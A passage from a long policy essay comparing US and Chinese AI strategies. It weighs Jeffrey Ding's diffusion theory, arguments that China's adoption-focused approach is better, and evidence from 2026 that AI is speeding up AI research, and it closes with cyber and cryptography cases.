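| Average rate of cloud computing adoption by firms, 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
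| Papers written jointly by company and university AI researchers, 2015–19 | Less than half the US number | Most in the world |

China almost matched the United States on innovation but ranked about 20 places lower on diffusion. Ding concluded that patents, papers and research budgets make China look more powerful, and more likely to sustain its rise, than it is. He also cited the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that measures of how widely information about new techniques circulated tracked later changes in productivity better than research spending and patents did.

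Ding accepts that China has adopted some technologies quickly, such as high-speed rail, which the government could build without waiting for it to be profitable, and mobile payments, which cost users little and had few credit cards to displace. But he thinks these striking examples mislead people. A small manufacturer will pay for industrial software or cloud computing only if it expects to profit, and Chinese firms had adopted both more slowly than American ones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) repeats the finding and adds that Chinese businesses had also been slow to adopt digital factories, industrial robots and smart sensors.

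One problem with the measure is that it partly reflects a country's size and income. A very large country will often do well on an index that counts only its top three universities or firms, even if the rest of the country is poor. Access to computers across the whole population depends much more on average income. Almost any large middle-income country with a few excellent universities could therefore show a diffusion deficit. Ding might answer that this is his point, since long-run growth depends on ordinary firms in places like Qinghai, a poor inland province. But he also told The Wire China that one of the simpler explanations for China's lag is that richer countries adopt new technology faster. If so, some of the deficit should disappear as China gets richer, whatever it does about skills.

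The count of universities is also an odd measure of diffusion because it is based on publishing at a leading conference, which is a research achievement. Ding uses it as a rough sign of where a student could get a decent education in AI, but a vocational college like the one Yuan attended would probably not be counted. Counting graduates who can install and maintain AI systems would be better, though that is much harder to do across countries.

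The figures are also old. The most recent in the table are from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the information technology ranking was eight years old when the State Council released the AI+ Opinions. The figures are decent evidence of how prepared China was for AI at the start of the decade, but they don't measure how quickly Chinese firms have adopted it since.

### Why Ding favoured the United States

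Ding concluded from this evidence that the United States was well placed to keep its technological edge. In an April 2025 interview (Wang 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*), he gave two main reasons. America had more institutions that could train ordinary AI engineers, and its universities and companies had closer links, which help ideas spread. He thought it was too early to say how well China would adopt AI, but noted that many Chinese companies still did not use cloud computing. That October, he still wrote that the United States was well positioned to win a race to spread AI.

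Ding worried that leaders in both countries believed in leading sectors. In 2018, Xi Jinping listed mechanisation, electrification and computerisation as breakthroughs that had remade the world, and suggested that AI would be next. Ding thought China's leaders had learned the wrong lesson from this history. For example, they had been much better at meeting their targets for research spending than those for education, although education does more to help a technology spread.

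Ding has been just as critical of Washington. He objected to denying visas to Chinese graduate students and to export controls on advanced chips, arguing that no country had monopolised the basic inventions of earlier industrial revolutions. He would rather the government spent more on community colleges and on the specialists who help small manufacturers adopt new equipment. He does not want to abandon frontier research, and he accepts that more research spending would indirectly help AI spread. But he complains that officials recommend it for every strategic technology and then neglect other measures.

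By September 2025, Ding was arguing that the United States was preparing for the wrong contest. His RAND paper *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint to AGI with a "diffusion marathon". Some people in national security circles believe in the sprint and expect the first country to reach AGI to win within a few years, but Ding expects the contest to last for decades, with no obvious finish line.

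The Action Plan did not reassure him. He told the South China Morning Post in January 2026 that it gestured at diffusion, for instance by calling slow adoption the main bottleneck. But he compared this to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out", because he thought the administration had done far more to damage America's long-run ability to spread AI than to improve it. In his October 2025 reply to reviewers, he gave turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers as an example of self-destructive policy. His confidence in the United States therefore depends on the country keeping the advantages he measured, and his measurements predate the current administration.

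Ding also translated a Chinese commentary on the AI+ Opinions for his newsletter, ChinAI. The commentary, *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”*, presents the plan as a three-step strategy for the next decade. Sheehan calls the plan's 70% and 90% targets "more gestural than actual" because no one can measure them, and refers readers to Ding's newsletter for more on that point.

The AI+ Opinions weaken Ding's earlier complaint that Chinese leaders think mainly about inventing things. The plan also leaves much of the detail to local officials, which fits his view that decentralised policy works better for a technology that keeps changing. He told The Wire China that a central plan for AI written a few years earlier might have been built around computer vision, and one written in 2024 almost entirely around large language models. But from his point of view, the targets partly concern the wrong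 thing. A phone with an AI assistant would presumably count towards the 70% target, but in his theory the productivity gains come from businesses changing how they work.

### Growth, armies and the frontier

Ding told senators that his argument applied especially to economic competition, meaning a state's ability to use new technology to grow faster than its rivals. He said it had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. He accepted that it might be right to put innovation first when assessing prestige, control of global supply chains or military power.

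This is a large concession, because many American officials care about AI mainly for military and intelligence reasons. A government that wants to break into an enemy's computer networks may need a few exceptionally good tools rather than millions of competent users. Ding points out that militaries have to spread technology too, since one can be the first to field an advanced system and still fail to adopt it across its branches. But a government can't use a theory of economic growth over decades to judge whether a rival's new model will be dangerous next year.

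Ding also acknowledges that innovation and diffusion usually go together. The country that pioneers a technology gets a head start in using it, and some of the know-how is hard to pick up from abroad. America's lead in frontier models could therefore help it spread AI. His distinction matters most when a country is much better at one than the other, as he believes China is.

The theory also depends on AI being a technology like electricity, and some people expect AI that can do research to break the historical pattern. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is different because it replaces workers so quickly. Such differences could undermine the part of the theory about skills in particular. If AI systems learned to install themselves and adapt to each business, a country would need far fewer engineers like Yuan, and a shortage of them would hold it back much less.

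### How well the theory holds up

Ding has few cases to work with because there have been only a few industrial revolutions. Britain, the United States and Japan differed in many ways besides how they trained engineers, and three cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences. Wei and Solingen see the book's statistical chapter as a partial remedy because it covers more countries. But that chapter is about software engineering skills and computerisation. It can support the claim that skills help a technology spread, but it provides much less evidence about whether faster diffusion decides which great power comes out ahead.

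The effect of skills is also hard to separate from that of everything else that helps a technology spread. Ding lists average income, common technical standards and competition between firms as other factors, and says he emphasised skills partly because they affect all the others. That is a reasonable basis for focusing a book on skills, but it doesn't show how much difference they made. Someone could agree that Japan computerised slowly but blame weak competition among its firms rather than a lack of skills.

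Wei and Solingen add that Ding should specify in advance which institutions make for good training, rather than infer this from a technology's spread. Ding concedes that he does not give precise criteria. The institutions have ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, and he argues that they all serve to broaden engineering knowledge. This could make the theory too easy to confirm, because in any country where a technology spread, a historian could probably find some school or association that seemed to do this.

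Daniel Drezner makes a similar complaint, that people can identify general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a government that had prepared for AI might have built the wrong institutions. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication from patents, by checking how many fields use a technology's vocabulary or cite its inventions. Job advertisements give another, by showing how many industries want people who know about the technology. On measures like these, AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain. That seems a good enough basis for planning, though it doesn't guarantee that AI will transform the economy.

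Drezner also doubts that politicians will act on a theory whose rewards arrive decades later, and he finds too little in the book about who wins and loses. Ding suggests that governments may neglect diffusion because its benefits go to a large, scattered group, whereas support for a leading industry helps a small group of firms. He responds to the doubt about long-term planning by saying that his job was to explain how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and that it is the politicians' job to work out what to do about it.

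The criticisms that matter most for comparing the two countries concern China's record. Kang points out that the book itself attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising total factor productivity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is bad at spreading technology, since successful diffusion should raise productivity. Some of the increase came from other sources, such as market reforms and workers moving from farms to factories, so the figure doesn't refute Ding, but it does at least show that China's economy absorbed a great deal of change.

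Kang added that China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of America's income per person to match the size of its economy. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population is also expensive to look after and to police. He noted that China's economy was only about 65% as large as America's, a smaller share than Japan reached at its peak. That figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its economy is already larger than America's, although its income per person is still far lower.

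Sheehan disagrees with Ding more directly. He thinks that over roughly 20 years China has done "a pretty amazing job" of using diffusion to move into more valuable production, from upgraded factories to the Internet+ campaign and the early waves of AI. The two differ partly on what counts as diffusion. The spread of easy-to-use apps in the Internet+ years is close to the kind of diffusion that Ding already says China does well. The upgrading of Chinese manufacturing is harder for Ding to explain, because it required many firms to change how they made things.

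Sheehan is nevertheless pessimistic about AI+, and one of his reasons is similar to Ding's. Setting up a restaurant on a payment app was fairly simple, but integrating a language model into a company's operations or robots into a production line takes skilled staff or specialised start-ups, and he doubts that China has enough of either in the right places. If China does spread AI faster than the United States over the next five to ten years, he expects the causes to be an economic recovery, cheaper ways of integrating AI, and the tenacity of Chinese entrepreneurs.

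He also suspects that China's technology boom between 2010 and 2020 was at least as much a result of the wider economic boom as a cause of it. This is a problem for anyone who uses diffusion to predict power, because fast-growing countries have more money to spend on new technology. If growth causes much of the diffusion, wide adoption of AI may be a sign that a country is already doing well, and copying its AI policy would not make another country rich.

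## The view that China has chosen the better race

Many analysts agree with Ding that spreading AI through the economy matters most, but they think China is the country acting on that idea. They argue that America is focused on AGI, which may be far off, while China is using the AI that already exists.

The best-known version of this view is an August 2025 New York Times essay by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu. They worried that Silicon Valley was so taken with AGI that it was alienating the public and "bypassing crucial opportunities" to use existing technology. They wrote that China was far less concerned with surpassing human intelligence. The essay was surprising coming from Schmidt, who had led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, credits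 him more than anyone with an earlier Washington consensus that AGI was close and that whoever got there first would probably win.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar case that summer with Kevin Frazier, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare. A commentary from CNAS (2025), apparently theirs, praised the White House for leaving AGI out of the Action Plan, because the term has no clear definition and doesn't help a government decide what to deploy. An essay in Just Security that July argued that AI has no endpoint like a moon landing, so America won't win just because OpenAI's models beat DeepSeek's on tests.

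Analysts who hold this view rely on five claims, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong. They say that cheap models bring returns sooner, that using AI generates the data and money to improve it, that China's factories give it an advantage in physical products, that free models attract foreign users, and that America has invested too heavily in data centres.

### Cheaper models and earlier returns

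According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, China's approach rests on the theory that models tailored to particular commercial needs will bring economic benefits sooner than frontier models. A factory that checks welds for cracks, for example, needs a model cheap enough to run all day on every camera, not one that can do graduate-level physics.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, an essay from early 2026, argues that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. To improve efficiency, Moonshot and MiniMax use "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for a given piece of text. DeepSeek's V3.2 saves computation by concentrating on selected parts of a long text, and Brookings says it nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Alibaba and Moonshot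 also use quantisation, which stores the numbers inside a model less precisely. This can halve the memory the model needs and may eventually let it run on a personal device.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, set out the same three lines of progress for a House committee that April, but was a little more cautious. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) mentions research showing that extreme quantisation makes models worse, and notes that American companies are pursuing it too. Some of the performance of Chinese models may also come from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though Chan thinks this is only part of the explanation. To the extent that distillation does contribute, China's cheap models depend on American companies continuing to pay for expensive ones.

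*China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) gives prices of $1.71 per million tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap may be smaller per finished job, because a weaker model may need more attempts and more checking by a person. The case for cheaper models is convincing for narrow, repetitive work such as inspecting welds or sorting customer complaints. It is much less convincing for drug research or complicated software, where the best model could easily be worth more than six times the price. A few years of savings from cheaper models also won't matter much if frontier models can soon take over whole jobs.

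### Data and revenue from use

Early adoption could also help China catch up at the frontier. CSIS suggests that earlier productivity gains could support better models and infrastructure, and that heavy everyday use could produce commercially valuable data.

Schmidt and Xu (2026) apply the idea to robots in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future*, arguing that the country that deploys them faster will collect more data, which will make the next robots more useful. Cities including Beijing, Wuhan and Shanghai are opening training sites where robots can practise and developers can record the results in a standard form. Some of these sites imitate shops, care homes and smart homes.

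This argument is strongest for robots, because developers can't download a billion examples of someone folding a towel the way they can download text. It is weaker for language models. China has 1.1 billion internet users, but CSIS points out that much of the data on the internet is in English. And when a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer normally gets no data from its use. Osaji notes that such models are also harder to make money from, because customers can run them without the developer's cloud service.

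Chan told the committee that closed American models had earned far more revenue than open Chinese ones. Fierce price competition may also leave Chinese companies with little to reinvest, as it did in electric cars. CSIS reports that the car industry's total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, even as it became a world leader. Wider use may plausibly lead to better models in Chinese robotics, but American companies have more revenue to spend on the next language models.

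### Factories and robots

Schmidt and Xu base their argument about hardware on the electric car industry. Robots need motors, sensors and batteries much like those in cars, so Chinese suppliers already make the parts in large numbers, and the cost of robot hardware has more than halved. Chinese companies have about 70% of the world market for lidar, the laser sensors that many robots and self-driving cars use to detect their surroundings. The Chinese robot maker Noetix sells a small humanoid for as little as $1,400.

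Brookings gives examples from everyday products. Nio, XPeng and BYD build voice assistants and driver-assistance features into their cars, and Alibaba, Xiaomi and Huawei sell smart glasses. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps by itself, to order food or book concert tickets, for example. Such phones have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps, however. Delivery drones and driverless delivery vehicles are becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai.

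Local governments push companies in the same direction. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, reports that the city of Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to developers who make a model open source, and five times as much for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. The essay argues that Americans should not assume China is settling for second best, and that Chinese leaders may have made a sincere and well-founded judgement about where the benefits of AI will end up.

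Both American Affairs and Schmidt overstate the national plan's 90% target. They describe it as a goal for integrating AI across key sectors, but the State Council's figure is for the use of smart devices and AI agents. Mike Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a better measure of AI use in factories. He writes that nearly half of the manufacturing equipment sold in China in one recent year had features such as machine vision or predictive maintenance. These are mostly older and simpler kinds of AI than the models in the AGI debate, but the figure does suggest that Chinese factories are good at adopting automation.

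China's advantage will last only if hardware remains the difficult part of robotics. Schmidt and Xu admit that many Chinese humanoids can't reliably do skilled work, that China still imports some high-end parts, and that its 150 or more humanoid start-ups probably involve a lot of waste. They think American companies such as Tesla and Physical Intelligence could still pull ahead through better software. Chan adds that Waymo and Tesla lead the world in self-driving technology.

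Even so, this is probably the strongest of the five claims. A network of parts suppliers takes many years to build, while Chinese companies have so far caught up quickly in software. An American company with excellent robot control software would still need someone to manufacture a million robots.

### Free models and foreign users

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, unlike most leading American ones. Brookings describes the Chinese approach as giving the model away for other developers to build on, then charging for integration and support. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are also expanding their cloud services abroad, particularly in poorer countries. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads, and some of their users are in America. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast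 and cheap".

An essay in American Affairs argues that China became America's peer in manufacturing by taking over the market with good-enough products at very low prices, and that Americans are about to be surprised in the same way again in AI.

One weakness of the comparison is that a free model is much easier to replace than a battery supplier. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are becoming commodities, noting that the top model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. The essay uses this to dispute the idea that one country could win everything by reaching AGI first. But easy switching also means that a start-up in Jakarta that uses Qwen this month may use an American model next month.

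It is also unclear how much China gains when a foreign company uses its models. Airbnb and its customers get most of the benefit of its cheaper customer service, and on Ding's theory that is a gain for the American economy. China would benefit more if free models led people to buy Chinese cloud services and chips, or to adopt Chinese technical standards. CSIS expects low prices to secure "future ecosystems and revenue streams" in developing countries. That could well happen, but downloads are weak evidence that it will.

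### The bet on data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Brookings warns that spending on this scale could crowd out other kinds of AI development, raise energy prices, hide problems such as rising unemployment, and pull the whole economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI". CSIS worries that the more America spends on high-end chips, huge data centres and larger models, the more it depends on that one route to growth.

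The bet could fail in two ways. Larger models might stop improving, leaving companies with a great deal of equipment that couldn't serve its purpose. Or the models might keep improving but bring in revenue too slowly to justify the companies' share prices. CSIS is more concerned about the financial risk, in which falling share prices spread from one sector to others. It cites a calculation that, excluding information-processing equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. That figure probably exaggerates the economy's dependence on this investment, because some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere without the data centres, and because America imports much of the equipment.

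Data centres can run today's models for paying customers as well as train future ones, so it is also too simple to call all this spending a bet on AGI. If AGI never came but hospitals and banks wanted much more AI, many of the data centres would still be useful. The claim holds only if demand for ordinary AI services falls well short of the capacity the companies have built.

China has spread its spending across more kinds of product than America has, but it has not necessarily wasted less. American Affairs reports that Xi Jinping complained in July 2025 about provinces all investing in AI, computing power and electric cars. CSIS points out that Chinese subsidies lower companies' profits and make investors wary, and that money spent on industries that develop too slowly would strain tight budgets.

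### What they want Washington to do

Most of these authors want the United States to promote adoption while continuing its work at the frontier. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt (2025) wants America to "compete on all fronts" by producing more energy for data centres, training workers, getting powerful models to small and medium-sized businesses, and regaining the lead in open models. In a later essay on robots, Schmidt and Xu also propose rebuilding the supply chain for parts with allies, trying out American robots in factories first, and possibly forming joint ventures with Chinese firms to learn from them. Such ventures would reverse the old arrangement in which Western companies taught Chinese partners how to make things.

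Brookings recommends grants and subsidised compute for developers of open models, along with technical standards for AI agents. In his testimony, Chan also asked for faster permits for power projects and more compute for university researchers. He would keep export controls on chips but put most of the government's effort elsewhere. He accepts that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered, so his advice assumes that other factors matter too.

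American Affairs imagines American cities offering vouchers for compute while Washington sets deadlines for companies to adopt AI, but concedes that Americans might find this incoherent or tyrannical. Its more practical suggestion is to build very large data centres on federal land in the west, near power lines and fibre-optic cables. CSIS doubts that either country can succeed without elements of the other's approach.

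Much of this advice is already in the Action Plan, including support for open models, faster permits and data centres on federal land. The criticism therefore applies less to the plan than to the priorities of the largest AI companies, and to a government that has been slower to spread AI than to help those companies build.

Other critics doubt the goal itself. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) quotes two analysts who concluded in Foreign Policy that "racing toward a myth is not sound policy". The CNAS commentary calls AGI an arbitrary term that may matter to industry insiders but not to national policy. CSET instead objects that America relies too heavily on large language models as its route to AGI, and recommends supporting several approaches at once, including robots that learn from the physical world. A government could follow CSET's advice while pursuing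 AGI harder than before, but accepting the Foreign Policy argument would mean no longer treating AGI as a goal.

### Have the advances of 2026 changed their minds?

The 2025 essays came out before AI companies were making much use of AI to build better AI. That August, Schmidt and Xu wrote that science had "yet to find a clear path" to intelligence beyond the human level. A year later, the path was a good deal clearer than they had suggested. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was already helping to build more powerful models, and that the company thought it could soon automate nearly all AI research. People still chose the goals and checked the results.

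Schmidt's view on timing has changed a lot, though not steadily in one direction. A few months before the New York Times essay, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that AI as capable as the world's top scientists would probably arrive by the end of the decade. In December 2025 he again gave a date, telling a Harvard audience that AI would be able to learn on its own within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). Mark (2026), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, reports him saying in late November 2026 that recursive self-improvement is happening now and that he can't keep up with it. This blog post links only to social media, so it is weak evidence of his exact words, but it fits the direction of his other statements.

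Schmidt has also become less worried about spending on AI. In an interview that the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised in October 2026, he said the AI boom was definitely not a financial bubble, because customers were paying for the tools and Anthropic's revenue was growing twice as fast as Google's ever had. This counts against the claim that America has overspent on data centres, at least for now. Schmidt is hardly a neutral judge, given his long history in the industry, but his interests were much the same when he warned about Silicon Valley's obsession with AGI.

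He still makes the case for adoption. At a conference in San Francisco on 22 October 2026, he said China was only about six months behind America in AI and had advantages in cost and speed of deployment, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He also predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. He now seems to think that very powerful AI is coming soon and that America could still lose out by failing to spread it.

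Shanahan's public comments in 2026 don't settle whether he has changed his mind. He said that no current language model should control a fully autonomous lethal weapon, in remarks that Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. That is a judgement about reliability, and someone who expected AGI in two years could agree with it. Brookings still says, in the summary of its June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, that the idea of a single race oversimplifies the two countries' goals, and that America leads in software and China in physical AI.

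American Affairs most directly considers whether the frontier companies are right. It says "genius-level AI coders and scientists" may arrive soon and calls AGI a turning point for civilisation, but argues that a superintelligence sitting idle in a data centre would do little for prosperity. It says the hardest step is turning progress on a computer into physical production, where China has the advantage. This is a better argument than doubting AGI, because it holds even if the technology succeeds. But a superintelligence probably wouldn't sit idle for long. It could presumably help design robots, write their software and plan new factories, and the country that had it might then catch up in manufacturing much faster than China did.

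## The view that frontier leadership will decide the outcome

Some people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, within a few years. They think Ding's history of machine tools and electricity is a poor guide to what comes next. They expect the country with the best models to come out ahead, even if its rival has put AI into far more clinics and steelworks.

Part of the case for frontier leadership would hold even without superintelligence. A country can gain some advantages in espionage and war with only a few people using its best models, and ordinary companies may find better models easier to use.

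### When AI does the research

Amodei made the main argument for this view in January 2025, in an essay on export controls that 404 Media quoted. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, he argued, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He said it was unclear whether a world in which only the United States and its allies had these models would last.

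He had in mind *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Suppose one company's models become able to do most of its research six months before a rival's do. The company then makes faster progress for those six months, so its lead in capability grows, and the larger lead gives it better automated researchers. Nothing like this happened in Ding's three cases, because technologies such as the electric motor did not do the research that improved them.

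According to Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, people in San Francisco and Washington conclude that whoever starts AI self-improvement first will win, and that what China does with robots, open models or AI+ is largely irrelevant. Qian thinks they are overlooking Chinese companies that automate their own research without calling it self-improvement.

In early 2025 all this was mostly a prediction. By the autumn of 2026 there was good evidence for its first step, that AI speeds up AI research. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR reviewed internal performance data, staffing and compute figures and employee surveys, and interviewed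 roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore cannot see the main reasons for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

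Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers would have to improve training efficiency for the overall pace of progress to double. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses that compute. If each had supplied half of earlier progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

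Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with no extra compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra settles on a very uncertain figure of about ten times, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

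If this acceleration feeds on itself, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also shows that the process could stall, because each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its doubled rate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That supports the expectation that the loop will continue, though a company might not notice a bottleneck until it reached one.

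A discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa, also of METR, gives an example of such a limit. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on work that every project needs and AI can't help with, then even instant coding would only double their output. They could test more ideas, but they would still have to think of good ones. METR's finding suggests that AI is now helping with more than typing code, but the redactions make it hard to know how much more.

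### Is AI research like mathematics?

Much of the argument depends on which parts of AI research a machine can do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explained in November why he had changed his mind about this. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

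Progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade Patel. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel also cites figures from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, the top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000. The OpenAI figure measures how much AI the researchers used, which could rise faster than the benefit they got from it.

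Toby Ord, a philosopher, objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand something, and a proof is often useful mainly for the ideas it leads to. An AI company will use a training method that nobody understands if testing shows that it makes the next model better. Patel's example is the transformer, the model design that researchers published in 2017 and that most chatbots now use. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

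One reader, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A company has to turn a vague aim such as good judgement into a test that the model can't pass by cheating. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also describes a study he supported, which examined training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In the study, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

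This is a good answer to the worry that every advance needs new help from doctors or lawyers. It is less convincing about judgement, because a model that learned a new video game in ten minutes could still be bad at deciding which research project should get a month of a company's compute.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on long, messy ones. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

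Their result doesn't contradict METR's, which also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Patel could also be right if a computer can check most of the work that improves a model. An agent that can't write a publishable paper might still find a training method that saves a company a billion dollars.

Researchers disagree less than they used to about how far AI will speed up AI research. In a November discussion in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gave their estimates. Erdil described a "software-only singularity", in which better AIs use a fixed pool of compute so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months. He put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, because he thinks the evidence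 is too thin to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025, Patel titled the first part of his podcast interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu "AGI will take another 3 decades". The two forecasts may not measure exactly the same thing, but Erdil's sceptical timeline has clearly moved earlier.

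Even Erdil's lower estimate, a 15% chance that one company makes ten years of progress in six months at some point in the next three years, gives a government good reason to care which country that company is in. The same estimate leaves an 85% chance that this doesn't happen, so it would also be foolish to neglect adoption. And the country that gets there first may not be able to use what it has built, since no country would win if people lost control of the AI systems. Kokotajlo thinks they probably will unless the AI companies slow down substantially.

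### Advantages that need only a few users

Ding told senators that his theory applied less to national security than to economic growth, and two cases from 2026 show why. In April, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

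An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to use it to break in. Attackers can find flaws in public reports, including ones that many organisations haven't yet fixed. A small team with a model like Mythos could therefore do a lot of damage, or collect a lot of intelligence, even if its country hadn't adopted AI anywhere else.

The advantage might not last long, though. If other developers kept to Epoch AI's trend, they would reach the same level about seven months later. By June, Anthropic itself had put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general release. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

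The second case concerns encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Their researchers had worked independently, testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed as long as the methods themselves. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their research methods. They wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics.

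This is stronger evidence for the value of a frontier lead than Mythos is, because clever people had been studying this mathematics for years. If a government had found the weaknesses first and kept them secret, it might have been able to read or forge messages that everyone else thought were secure. How useful that would have been depends on how serious the weaknesses are, which the companies have not disclosed. But the discovery took a few researchers and an unreleased model, and did not depend on whether the country's restaurants and factories used AI.

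However, two companies made the discovery separately, so neither was far enough ahead to remain the only one that had it. They are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the first company had it alone for a week or several months. Anthropic also pointed out that laboratories outside America are doing research.

The defence, meanwhile, depends on diffusion, because every bank, hospital and ministry that relies on the affected methods has to replace them. The faster a country does this, the less time it is exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. Ding's view that countries need large numbers of competent engineers applies well to this job, even though the weaknesses were discovered at the frontier.

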